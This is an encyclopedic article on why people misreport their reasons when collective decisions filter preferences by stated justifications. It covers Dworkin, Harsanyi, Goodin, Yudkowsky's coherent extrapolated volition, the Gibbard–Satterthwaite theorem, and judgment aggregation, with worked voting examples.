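# Strategic misreporting of reasons when decisions depend on stated justifications

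## Decisions that depend on the reasons people give

Strategic misreporting of reasons means giving a justification other than one's real one to get a result one prefers. People can do this whenever a decision depends on why they want something as well as on what they want. For example, in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang (2000) cites in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the United States Supreme Court ruled that a state may not take a child away from a divorced woman because she married a man of another race, since the law may not act on private prejudice. A relative who asked for the same custody order but spoke only of the child's schooling would be offering a different ground, whatever their real motive.

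The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the field as the study of how individual inputs, such as votes, preferences and judgments, are aggregated into collective outputs. An *aggregation rule*, such as majority voting, turns many people's reports into one collective result. Most such rules use only what people say they want. A *justification filter* also counts or discounts a want according to the reasons people report for it. A person's *stated reason* is the justification they report, which may differ from what motivates them. *Strategic misreporting* is reporting a want or a reason untruthfully to get an outcome one prefers. For example, a voter misreports a want by ranking a tolerable front-runner above a favourite who has no chance of winning. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever get a better outcome for themselves by reporting untruthfully.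 The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that few voting rules have this property.

### Why a plain count is not enough

Classical utilitarians hold that the best policy produces the greatest total satisfaction, and they count every satisfaction alike, whatever its source. Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, imagined a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If each of *n* majority members gains *b* from the minority's removal, and each of *m* minority members loses *c*, removal increases total satisfaction whenever *nb* > *mc*, or *n*/*m* > *c*/*b*. Some ratio of haters to victims meets that condition, however mild the prejudice and however grave the loss. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, dismissed such cases as unrealistic because, he argued, no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to outweigh the suffering. Chang answers that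 the desires need not be intense if the Nazis are numerous and the victims few. Counting hateful satisfactions at a tenth of their strength only raises the required ratio tenfold, so a large enough majority would still meet it. Chang therefore wants to exclude such satisfactions entirely.

The economist Amartya Sen compared two hypothetical policies affecting a richer and a poorer person. Under one, an egalitarian government moves wealth from the richer person to the poorer. Under the other, the government lets the poorer person torture the richer one, and the torturer enjoys it. Sen stipulated that each person has the same utility under both policies, so anyone who judges the policies only by utility must call them equally good.

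People also want things because they are mistaken about a fact or hold a doctrine they have never examined. Williams suggested that utilitarians ignore any distress that comes only from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who counts such distress becomes, in Chang's phrase, "in part, a political pollster", and acts on popular opinions that he or she thinks are baseless.

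Excluding some wants from a decision also has critics. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated *personal* preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from *external* preferences, about what other people should get, and argued that counting external preferences counts some people twice. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is undercounting and denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang concedes that "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, and instead bases the exclusion on content, because a Nazi's preference denies the equality that is the reason for counting anybody's preferences. This argument seems stronger, but it makes exclusion depend on the reason behind a want, and people can want the same thing for different reasons. In Dworkin's own example, a white applicant to a law school may favour excluding Black applicants out of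 contempt, which is an external preference, or to improve the applicant's own chances, which is a personal one.

Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 favour the segregated school, 45 of them out of contempt and 15 for the sake of their own chances, while 40 oppose it. If everyone is honest, a filter that removes preferences based on contempt leaves 15 in favour and 40 against. If 26 of the 45 say they are thinking of their own chances, the filtered count is 41 to 40 and the school stays segregated. The claim has to be believable, and a retired dentist would struggle to make it. If he cites his grandson's chances instead, he is reporting another external preference, because Dworkin puts partial affection in the same class as contempt.

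Dworkin also allows that a person may have both kinds of preference at once. Such a person can mention only the respectable one without lying, and their desire for the policy still counts in full. To detect this, an official would have to find out whether the person would still want the policy without the contempt, which is much harder to establish than whether the stated reason is true.

### Harsanyi's exclusion and Goodin's laundering

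In the 1970s, the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed purifying people's preferences in two steps before adding them up. The first step replaces a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour, with *true* preferences, which the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. The second step gives no weight to true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, though the person who holds them remains a member of the moral community. Harsanyi argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite.

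Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, attacked the first step. Harsanyi measured the strength of wants by the risks people will take to satisfy them, but set aside choices that seem to come from rashness or strong excitement. Heath thought the result was inconsistent and a potential threat to liberty. On the second step, Harsanyi acknowledged that he had no general theory of which interests are legitimate, and said that a satisfactory one would be a major advance. He also granted that reliable information about people's true preferences is often missing, but did not consider that people might deliberately give false information.

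The name for this kind of operation comes from the political theorist Robert Goodin. In *Laundering preferences* (Goodin 1995, first published in 1986), he argued that utilitarians should try to launder any "dirty" preferences before they fall back on individual rights. Rights mostly work as output filters, which forbid certain decisions whatever people want. An input filter works earlier and excludes certain desires from being counted. Goodin preferred input filters because a government that weighs a humiliating preference has already insulted its target, even if a constitutional right later blocks the policy.

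To justify such a filter without simply imposing outside values, Goodin looked for grounds in people's own preferences. Choices can misrepresent what a person wants, as when someone chooses in ignorance. People may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if others do the same. They may have preferences about their preferences, like a smoker who wishes not to crave cigarettes, or they may be logically committed to such higher-order preferences without noticing. The boldest argument of this last kind concerns the sadist. Humiliating a person is more satisfying than kicking a dog only because others recognise the person's dignity, so the sadist's own pleasure presupposes a public policy that upholds that dignity. The argument is ingenious but narrow, since it does not apply to Williams's majority, who take no pleasure in degrading anyone and merely want the minority gone. For wants of that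 sort, Goodin borrows Harsanyi's argument that the reason for adding up preferences at all is human sympathy, which cannot require anyone to serve cruelty.

Goodin also thought that people do much of the laundering themselves. Some arguments that carry weight in private cannot be made in public, and people making collective decisions tend to express their public-spirited preferences and hold back the selfish ones. In Thai village meetings, for instance, anthropologists found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, as community values gained importance during the discussion. People also suppress preferences for strategic advantage, which Goodin noticed but too quickly set aside as a passing distortion that shifts with circumstances. Once a standing rule rewards some reasons and penalises others, the same reasons stay advantageous, and everyone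 can learn which they are.

Goodin's practical proposal shows that a filter on spoken reasons may do little to change which laws pass. He suggested extending the rules of parliamentary courtesy so that legislators could not insult groups of citizens in debate. He accepted that legislators could still introduce and pass measures meant to disadvantage a racial minority, and that their real motives might be an open secret, as long as they left the racist justification out of the record. He thought the gesture was still worth making because people's dignity depends heavily on symbols.

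### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a superintelligent machine should do for humanity, supposing that engineers could make it do anything in particular. He begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but does not serve his *volition*, which is roughly what he would choose if he had the facts right. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to everyone. The machine would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

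In Yudkowsky's proposal, the weight of a preference depends on its strength and consistency as well as on how many people hold it. He uses the word *muddle* for self-contradiction in a person's volition, and says that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. If such a system relied on testimony, people would gain by sounding passionate and consistent.

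Yudkowsky's second story about Fred shows why extrapolating a person's volition is not meant to rely on testimony. Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that someone can look inside Fred's mind and finds that Fred hates Steve, that his talk of protecting others is rationalization, and that he believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill. If his hatred shrank, he would be horrified at his earlier plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. The counterfactual test is whether a person would still want something without the suspect motive, and a listener cannot apply that test to the law school applicant.

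Some people may still want to harm others after any amount of reflection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, includes a 2023 note by Yudkowsky on this case, prompted by Thomas Cederborg. In the example, people's extrapolated wishes bargain with one another, and if the bargaining fails, a lottery makes one person dictator. 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, the rest would create a heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand almost everything in return for agreeing not to hold it. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the lottery as a starting point. The example assumes that the 1% really want to do harm, but if a procedure took people's word for their wishes, people could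 gain the same advantage by pretending to want it.

Yudkowsky had sketched a filter for such cases in an online forum discussion in 2010. A critic of CEV feared that vengeful and superstitious people would spoil the result, and wanted to choose whose volitions went into it. Yudkowsky preferred to include everyone and filter their volitions, meaning the various ways each person's values might develop under extrapolation. A volition would pass if it took account of the volition of someone who unconditionally took account of it. Purely selfish end points fail, and so do values that stay fixed no matter what anyone else thinks. He included "unconditionally" to exclude cooperation that is only a calculated response to the other side's strategy. He called the test something of a hack.

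Participants in a later thread on the forum argued about whether dogma would survive extrapolation at all. One doubted that religious fundamentalists' values are *reflectively consistent*, meaning that fundamentalists would still endorse them after thinking through everything else they believe and want. This participant thought that values based on false beliefs and fear would disappear. Another doubted that anyone's values are consistent in that sense, and thought it was wishful to expect other people's idealized values to come to match one's own present ones. The second participant added that anyone really confident of this should be willing to write the conclusion into the machine directly. The first declined because they weren't certain, and admitted to being frightened of doctrines that might survive extrapolation.

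A filter that rewards consistency will not reliably keep dogma out. Consistency depends on how a person's beliefs and wants fit together, and a thorough fanatic may be more consistent than a tolerant person with ordinary conflicts. There is some evidence for the optimistic view, since a participant in the 2010 discussion pointed out that few people who give up a religion still believe that unbelievers should burn in hell.

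### Where a lie can enter

Harsanyi and Goodin focused mainly on which wants should count and said much less about how to find out what lies behind them. Goodin notes in a footnote that one can learn people's preferences more accurately by asking them or by inferring the preferences indirectly. Yudkowsky's proposal adds a third method, simulating an idealized person. A lie affects each method differently.

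In the strict form of the justification filter, officials ask people for their reasons, so a lie can directly affect the decision. Suppose a person's real reason is *r* and their stated reason is *s*. The filter gives their want a weight *w*(*s*) between 0 and 1, which depends on *s* but not on *r*. Someone whose real reason has a weight of 0 can therefore get full weight for a want that would otherwise be excluded, if they know of a believable reason with a weight of 1 and state that instead.

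Officials may instead infer reasons from other evidence, such as conduct. Economists study spite with "money-burning" games, in which players can pay to destroy other players' earnings. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* defines the motive as a willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to oneself. A player who pays only to make someone else lose money has given evidence of malice, and lying about the reason does not change that evidence. People who know they are being watched can still behave differently, but doing so may require giving up something they want.

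In theory, a simulation of the idealized person is the hardest of the three to deceive. Yudkowsky imagines a machine with either a complete readout of Fred's brain or an approximate model of his mind. The readout would include Fred's intention to deceive as well as his false statement, but nobody has such a readout. If an approximate model is based largely on what Fred has said and written, his lies help shape the model that the machine then idealizes.

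People can sincerely believe the false reasons they give. Arbital gives the example of someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they are acting out of kindness. If this person saw a printout of their emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. A liar would already know what was on the printout. Fred's story about Steve could be a lie or a sincere mistake, although the word "rationalization" suggests that he believes it. The difference matters for any remedy, because a penalty for lying gives liars a reason to stop, but people who believe their stated reasons would see nothing to correct.

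## What strategy-proofness theorems rule out

People who lie about their motives are easier to study than people who misunderstand them, because liars respond to incentives. Social choice theorists usually assume that people know what they want and will misreport it whenever that gets them a better outcome. In the 1970s they proved that, on this assumption, hardly any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes is strategy-proof, meaning that voters can never gain by misreporting. A justification filter has a further problem, even where those theorems leave room for honest voting.

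### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1961, the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson wrote that probably every voting procedure sometimes lets a voter gain by voting insincerely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this for all significant procedures that do not use chance in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently published a proof in 1975. Their theorem covers rules that choose one option from a list using only the ranking each voter submits. A voter who gains by submitting a false ranking *manipulates* the rule.

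Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, later stated precisely that if a rule uses rankings to select a single option without using chance, then someone can manipulate it, it is dictatorial, or it has at most two possible outcomes. A rule is *dictatorial* if one particular voter always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes, whatever the others submit.

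The number of possible outcomes is the number of options that can win. If a ballot lists ten candidates but the rule can only ever elect two of them, the theorem does not apply. The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options and that the rule always produces one winner. Gibbard thought it pointless to ask whether voters can manipulate a rule that allows ties until someone specifies how to break the ties.

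A small election shows what manipulation looks like. Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing a use for an empty lot by Borda count, which gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for last. Ana's true ranking is garden, playground, car park, kiosk. Ben and Carla both rank the options car park, playground, kiosk, garden.

| Option | Points if Ana is honest | Points if Ana lies |
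|---|---|---|
| Car park | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Playground | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Garden | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| Kiosk | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

If Ana ranks the options honestly, the car park wins, which is her third choice. If she submits the ranking playground, garden, kiosk, car park, the playground wins, which is her second choice. She has to lie about both the playground and the car park, because moving only the playground to the top would leave them tied at seven points.

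### Why the theorem holds

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof that uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if an option wins whenever all the group's members rank it first, no matter how everyone else votes. A dictator is a decisive group of one. The proof takes any strategy-proof rule with at least three possible winners, starts with the group of all voters, and shrinks it to a single person.

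The whole electorate is decisive. Take some set of ballots on which *a* wins, and replace them one at a time with ballots that rank *a* first. If one of these replacements made *a* lose, a voter who sincerely held the new ranking could get their first choice by submitting the old ballot instead. Strategy-proofness rules this out, so *a* still wins when every ballot ranks it first.

The next step shows when a smaller group is decisive. Suppose *a* wins although only the members of some group rank it first and everyone else ranks it last. No outsider can make *a* lose by changing their ballot, because they would prefer any other winner, so the change would be a successful manipulation. Members of the group can also rearrange the lower places on their ballots without making *a* lose, for the same reason as before. The group can therefore always secure *a*, and Ninjbat shows by a similar series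 of swaps that it can secure every other option too.

A decisive group with at least two members can be split into one member, Ana, and the rest. Suppose Ana and all the voters outside the group rank *a* first and *b* last, while the rest of the group ranks *b* first and *a* last. Ninjbat proves that if everyone's first choice is *a* or *b*, one of those two must win. If *b* wins, the rest of the group has secured it even though everyone else ranks it last, so the rest of the group is decisive without Ana. If *a* wins, Ninjbat changes the other voters' ballots one by one until everyone except Ana ranks a third option, *c*, first and *a* last. After each change, *a* must still win, since otherwise somebody could gain by lying. Ana has then secured *a* against everyone else, so she is decisive alone.

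In both cases a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the step eventually leaves one person, who is the dictator. The proof needs the third option *c*, and the conclusion is false with only two options. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, because voting against one's preferred option can only help the other.

The theorem guarantees only that some voter, in some situation, could gain by lying. In *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the 1973 paper, Vlek (2009) lists ignorance and integrity among the reasons why voters might not lie. Ana, for example, had to know how both of her neighbours would vote. But Friedgut, Keller and colleagues found that a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ranking has a non-negligible probability of gaining under any three-option rule that is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners.

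Similar results hold for rules that do not simply pick a winner. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) covers rules that produce a complete ranking for the group, such as a town's list of priorities. The rules must treat all voters equally and put one option above another whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategy-proof with five or more options and an even number of voters, or with four options and a number of voters divisible by four. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the original theorem to prove a limit on how well any strategy-proof method can train an AI system on people's judgments.

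### Ballots that include reasons

Gibbard derived his voting result from a more general theorem about *game forms*, which also covers procedures that ask for more than a ranking, such as a justification filter. A game form specifies what each participant may do and which outcome follows from each combination of actions, but not how much anyone likes the outcomes. In symbols, participant *i* picks a strategy *s<sub>i</sub>* from a set *S<sub>i</sub>*, and a function *g* turns the strategies (*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>n</sub>*) into an outcome. The strategies can be rankings, marks out of ten, speeches, or rankings with written justifications attached.

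Gibbard asked whether participants in a game form need to guess what others will do. He could not ask whether they gain by lying, because a game form does not specify which strategy counts as honest. A strategy is *dominant* for a participant if it serves their preferences at least as well as any alternative, whatever everyone else does. A game form is *straightforward* if every participant has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. A *dictator* is a participant who can force any possible outcome through their choice of strategy. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

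Any straightforward game form can be turned into a voting rule. Let σ<sub>i</sub>(*P*) be a dominant strategy for participant *i* with preferences *P*, and suppose a clerk collects everyone's rankings and plays the matching dominant strategy for each person. This gives the voting rule *v*(*P*<sub>1</sub>, …, *P<sub>n</sub>*) = *g*(σ<sub>1</sub>(*P*<sub>1</sub>), …, σ<sub>n</sub>(*P<sub>n</sub>*)). Nobody gains by giving the clerk a false ranking, because the clerk already plays the best strategy for the true one. The voting rule is therefore strategy-proof, and if it has three or more outcomes it must have a dictator. With a little more work, one can show that the same person can dictate in the original game form. Gibbard's own proof that there is a dictator used Arrow's theorem, an earlier impossibility result about combining individual rankings into a group ranking.

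Therefore, even when ballots include justifications, if a filter has three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, some people will sometimes have to guess what others will write before they can decide what to write themselves. But many decisions that call for reasons are between yes and no. The theorem does not cover decisions with only two outcomes, so they need a different argument.

### Two people who want the same thing

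Suppose a town is deciding whether to ban shops from opening on Sundays. Ruth and Sam want the ban equally. Ruth wants it because she thinks shop workers need a day off, and Sam wants it only because his religious doctrine requires it. The town's officials accept Ruth's reason and discount Sam's. They want a rule that gives Ruth's preference more weight and under which both people tell the truth.

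No such rule exists, and the proof takes only a few steps.

1. Describe each person by a pair (*p*, *r*), where *p* is their ranking of the outcomes and *r* is their real reason. Assume that their satisfaction depends on *p* alone. They care about what the town does and not about which reason the officials write down for them.
2. Assume that anyone can report any pair, and hold everyone else's reports fixed. Let *x* be the outcome if a person reports (*p*, *r*), and let *y* be the outcome if that person reports (*p*, *r′*).
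3. If *p* ranks *x* above *y*, a person whose real reason is *r′* gains by reporting *r*.
4. If *p* ranks *y* above *x*, a person whose real reason is *r* gains by reporting *r′*.
5. Under a strategy-proof rule neither person can gain, so *p* must rank *x* and *y* equally.

If rankings contain no ties, *x* and *y* are the same outcome. Replacing everyone's reasons, one person at a time, would then never change the result, so a strategy-proof rule ignores reasons completely. If rankings can contain ties, a person's reason may still decide between outcomes that the person ranks equally. For example, if Sam does not care which of two streets gets a new bench, the officials could let his reason decide. They still could not use it to make him worse off than Ruth, which was the purpose of the filter.

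The argument is more basic than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because it needs only two outcomes, two possible reasons and one participant. It holds however officials judge reasons, whether through a panel of philosophers or a crude list of forbidden words, as long as people can work out which answers pass.

Economists have met the same obstacle in implementation theory, which studies the outcomes a planner can bring about by setting the rules of a game. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, point out that if participants have no evidence to show, a planner cannot make the outcome depend on anything beyond their preferences. One of their examples is a personal injury trial. The judge wants the compensation to equal the damage, but whatever the damage, the plaintiff wants more money and the defendant wants to pay less. If the two sides can only talk,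 a trial about a small injury is the same game as a trial about a large one. Both trials have the same equilibria (combinations of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), so the judge cannot rely on the compensation to match the damage. In the town, Sam's real reason corresponds to the damage, because it matters to the officials but does not change what Sam wants.

This version of the argument does not require dominant strategies, so officials cannot avoid it by accepting a weaker guarantee of good behaviour. It does assume that the participants all know the facts the planner lacks, and that the planner wants every equilibrium to produce the right outcome. Kartik and Tercieux (2008), in *Implementation with Evidence*, note that theorists commonly treated two situations as identical if everyone's preferences were the same in both. Without evidence, no set of rules could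 have produced different outcomes in the two situations anyway.

### A ban with sixty supporters

Now suppose the town has 100 residents. Sixty want the Sunday ban, 25 of them only on doctrinal grounds, as Sam does. The other 40 oppose the ban for reasons that the officials accept. The officials ignore residents whose only reasons are doctrinal, and impose the ban if more of the remaining residents favour it than oppose it.

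As with the segregated school, false reasons can reverse the result. If everyone reports honestly, the count is 35 in favour and 40 against, and the ban fails. If the 25 believers instead say they are worried about shop workers, the count is 60 to 40 and the ban passes. It would also pass if only six of them did so.

Sam does not need to know what the others are planning. Let *Y* be the number of other residents whom the officials count in favour, and *N* the number whom they count against. If Sam admits his real reason, the officials ignore him and the ban passes when *Y* > *N*. If he gives Ruth's reason, it passes when *Y* + 1 > *N*. The second condition holds whenever the first does, and also when *Y* = *N*. Lying about his reason sometimes gets Sam the ban and never prevents it, so it is a dominant strategy for him. Ana's lie about the empty lot was riskier, because it could have given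 her a worse result than honesty if her neighbours had voted differently.

If all the believers follow their dominant strategy, the count is 60 to 40, the same as in a plain majority vote, so the filter's only effect is to make 25 people lie. The effect is worse if only some of them are willing to lie. Suppose 20 of the 25 refuse, perhaps because the same doctrine forbids lying, and the other five give Ruth's reason. The count is then 40 to 40 and the ban fails. The officials have discounted the 20 truthful believers and given full weight to the five liars, although all 25 had the same real reason.

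*The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) cites a theorem by Larsson and Svensson about choices between two options when nobody is indifferent. The strategy-proof rules under which either option can win are exactly those known as *voting by committees*. Such a rule lists the groups whose support is enough to pass the ban, and any larger group that contains one of them must also be on the list. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (2024) calls the same family *extended majority voting rules*. The town's rule would still be strategy-proof if it required a two-thirds majority or gave the mayor three votes, but not if the weight of a vote depended on the reason the voter reports. If the town also wants to treat all voters alike and favour neither option, it must use majority voting and can choose only how to break ties.

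### Longer forms and cleverer interviews

Officials might hope to get the truth from Sam with a more elaborate procedure, such as an essay followed by two rounds of interviews. The *revelation principle* covers all such procedures at once. For any equilibrium of any procedure, there is a *direct* procedure with the same outcome in which people simply report their private information and have no incentive to lie. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, credits Gibbard's 1973 paper with the first version. The clerk who plays everyone's dominant strategy for them is an example of the principle. Several economists later extended it to weaker kinds of equilibrium, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

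The Academy also sketches a proof. Call a person's private information their *type*, which in the town is the pair (*p*, *r*). Suppose that in equilibrium a person of type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*), which may contain lies. In the direct procedure, the person reports a type, and a report of *t′* leads to the outcome that *m*(*t′*) would have produced in the original procedure. Someone of type *t* had nothing to gain by sending *m*(*t′*) in the original procedure, so they have nothing to gain by reporting *t′* in the direct one and can tell the truth.

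Applying this construction to the officials' filter turns it into a plain majority vote. In equilibrium under the original filter, Sam says he is worried about shop workers, and the officials count his preference in full. Under the direct procedure, he tells them his reason is doctrinal, and they must still count his preference in full because lying would have got him the same result. The officials therefore end up counting everyone who wants the ban, whatever their reasons.

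The same reasoning covers the essays and interviews. If some elaborate procedure gave Ruth a better outcome than Sam in equilibrium, the matching direct procedure would too, and Sam would gain by reporting Ruth's type, which contradicts the revelation principle. If people are uncertain about each other, the argument applies to their expected satisfaction instead, and it holds only if Ruth and Sam have the same expectations about everyone else. A procedure could sometimes separate them if belonging to his congregation gave Sam different beliefs about how many people share his doctrine.

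### Known exceptions to the classical theorem

Some voting rules avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem when voters' preferences are limited to certain rankings. Suppose the town allows Sunday opening and has to choose a closing time. Each resident has an ideal hour and likes other hours less the further they are from it, which theorists call *single-peaked* preferences. The town can then ask for everyone's ideal hour and choose the median. If five residents want 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 o'clock, the shops close at 6. Eva, who wants 8, gains nothing by asking for midnight, because the median is still 6. Asking for an hour before 6 would move the closing time further from her ideal. The rule is strategy-proof, has many possible outcomes and has no dictator.

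The median rule can reward lying if officials exclude people whose reasons they reject. Suppose they reject Eva's reason and leave her out. The other people's ideal closing times are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and if the rule takes the lower of the two middle values, the shops close at 5. Eva prefers 6, so she gives a different reason. Limiting the rankings that people can hold removes opportunities to lie about rankings, but two people with the same ranking can still have different reasons. The restriction would help only if each ranking went with a single reason, and then the officials would not need to ask for reasons.

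Using chance is another way around the theorem. In the 1977 paper, Gibbard studied *decision schemes*, which use people's rankings to set the probability of each option. One strategy-proof scheme draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard called these examples unattractive, but proved that every strategy-proof decision scheme is a random mixture of two kinds of scheme. A *unilateral* scheme lets only one voter affect the outcome, and a *duple* scheme restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options and the scheme must never select one that everybody ranks below some other option, the only strategy-proof schemes are those that choose a dictator at random.

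Drawing a ballot at random elicits honest rankings, but filtering the ballots first strengthens the incentive to lie about reasons. Suppose the officials draw only from ballots with acceptable reasons. If everyone is honest, the chance of a ban is 35/75, about 46.7%. If Sam alone changes his reason, it rises to 36/76, about 47.4%, and if all 25 believers do so, it reaches 60%. In the filtered majority vote, Sam's lie changed the outcome only if the count was otherwise tied, but in the lottery it always improves his chances. The general argument also applies to lotteries. If two reasons led to different lotteries for the same ranking, somebody with that ranking would prefer one of the lotteries and would report the reason that leads to it.

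Payments can also make honesty a dominant strategy. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves designed procedures that ask people how much they would pay for a public project and charge them fees that depend on what the others report. With suitable preferences over money, nobody gains by exaggerating or understating that amount. But these procedures measure how much people want something without measuring their reasons for wanting it. If Ruth and Sam would each pay $50 for the ban, the argument about equal wants still applies to them, with a fee included in each outcome.

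### Assumptions that a filter could exploit

The argument about equal wants depends on a few assumptions, and a filter may work where one of them is false. One is that anyone can report any reason, which no longer holds if reasons can be checked. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that hard evidence, which a person can produce only if a certain fact is true, can let a planner take account of more than preferences.

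Strategy-proofness theorems also assume that people don't mind lying, but many do. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) proves that an arbitrarily small preference for honesty lets a planner make outcomes depend on the facts in any way the planner wants, if the planner has a suitable way to punish people and the participants all know the facts. Officials in a real town would rarely know that residents were this well informed about each other's motives.

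A small preference for honesty helps the officials' simple filter less. Suppose each of the 25 believers will lie only if their own lie changes the result, and a tie means no ban. If nobody lies, the count is 35 to 40, and one lie would make it 36 to 40, so nobody has a reason to start. If all 25 lie, the count is 60 to 40, and any one of them could tell the truth without losing the ban. But if exactly six lie, the count is 41 to 40 and each of the six lies is necessary, so this outcome is stable too, and all 25 get the ban they want. Lying is no longer a dominant strategy, but six believers who can agree on who should lie will still defeat the filter.

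Officials may also find evidence of people's reasons in what else those people want. A law guaranteeing shop workers a weekday off would satisfy much of Ruth's concern and none of Sam's, so the two might rank it differently if the officials added it to the ballot. If they did, their wants would no longer be equal, and the officials could treat them differently without asking for reasons. But the ballot would then have three possible outcomes, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply, and Sam could pretend to like the compromise if that helped him.

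Neighbours may also know why Sam wants the ban. Suppose everyone in the town knows everyone else's real reason, and the officials record for each person whatever reason most residents report. If all 100 tell the truth, no single liar can change the record, so honesty is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to say that the believers are worried about shop workers. The 60 residents who want the ban prefer that equilibrium, and they have enough votes to bring it about on their own. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the revelation principle does not address this problem of multiple equilibria.

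The first step of the argument assumes that people care only about the outcome, which may not be true of Sam. He may want the town to honour the Sabbath, and a ban adopted to give shop workers leisure might not satisfy him. Dietrich and List call people *outcome-oriented* if they care only about the final decision, and *reason-oriented* if they care only about which reasons the group adopts for it. A reason-oriented believer would lose something he values by reporting Ruth's reason, because the town would then be more likely to adopt it. Dietrich and List prove that premise-based voting, in which a group votes on the reasons and derives its decision from them, is strategy-proof for reason-oriented people but not for people in general.

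## Voting on reasons and voting on conclusions

Whether people care about outcomes or reasons matters most in groups that vote on the reasons themselves. Three judges in a contract case may vote on whether there was a binding contract and on whether the defendant broke it, and find against the defendant only if a majority says yes to each question. *Judgment aggregation* is the study of how groups can combine such yes-or-no answers when the questions are logically connected. Each judge's answers serve as stated reasons for the verdict that judge favours. The group acts only on reasons that most of its members accept, so its vote works as a kind of justification filter without any officials.

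### The tenure committee

Dietrich and List use the example of a three-member university committee. Under the university's regulations, a candidate deserves tenure if and only if they are good at both teaching and research. All the members accept this rule, but they disagree about the candidate.

| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Deserves tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
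| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Most members think the candidate is good at teaching and most think the candidate is good at research, but most would refuse tenure. Theorists call this the *discursive paradox*.

The committee can avoid the contradiction in two ways. In *premise-based voting*, it votes only on teaching and research (the premises) and applies the regulations to the results, so the candidate gets tenure. In *conclusion-based voting*, it votes only on tenure and takes no position on the premises, so the candidate is denied tenure. The philosopher Philip Pettit and other deliberative democrats prefer premise-based voting because they think a group should base its decisions on reasons it has adopted together. Conclusion-based voting suits people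 who think a group needs to agree only on what to do, and that members may keep their reasons private.

Supporters of premise-based voting also argue that it is more accurate. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, independently of everything else. If the candidate is good at both, three honest members will grant tenure about 61% of the time under premise-based voting and 49% of the time under conclusion-based voting. Conclusion-based voting is more accurate for weaker candidates. If the candidate is good at only one of the two, it correctly refuses tenure 89% of the time, compared with 83% for premise-based voting.

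### Denying a premise one believes

These figures assume honest votes. Suppose members 2 and 3 care only about refusing tenure. Under conclusion-based voting, they can vote against it directly. Under premise-based voting, if member 3 votes honestly that the research is good, she and member 1 outvote member 2 on research, and the candidate gets tenure. She can prevent this by voting that the research is not good, so that the candidate fails on research by two votes to one and is refused tenure. Member 2 could get the same result by voting against the candidate's teaching, even though he thinks it is good.

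Neither of them needs to know how the others will vote. Voting against both premises sometimes blocks tenure and never helps the candidate, so it is a dominant strategy for anyone who cares only about denying the candidate tenure. Sam was in the same position when he claimed to be worried about shop workers.

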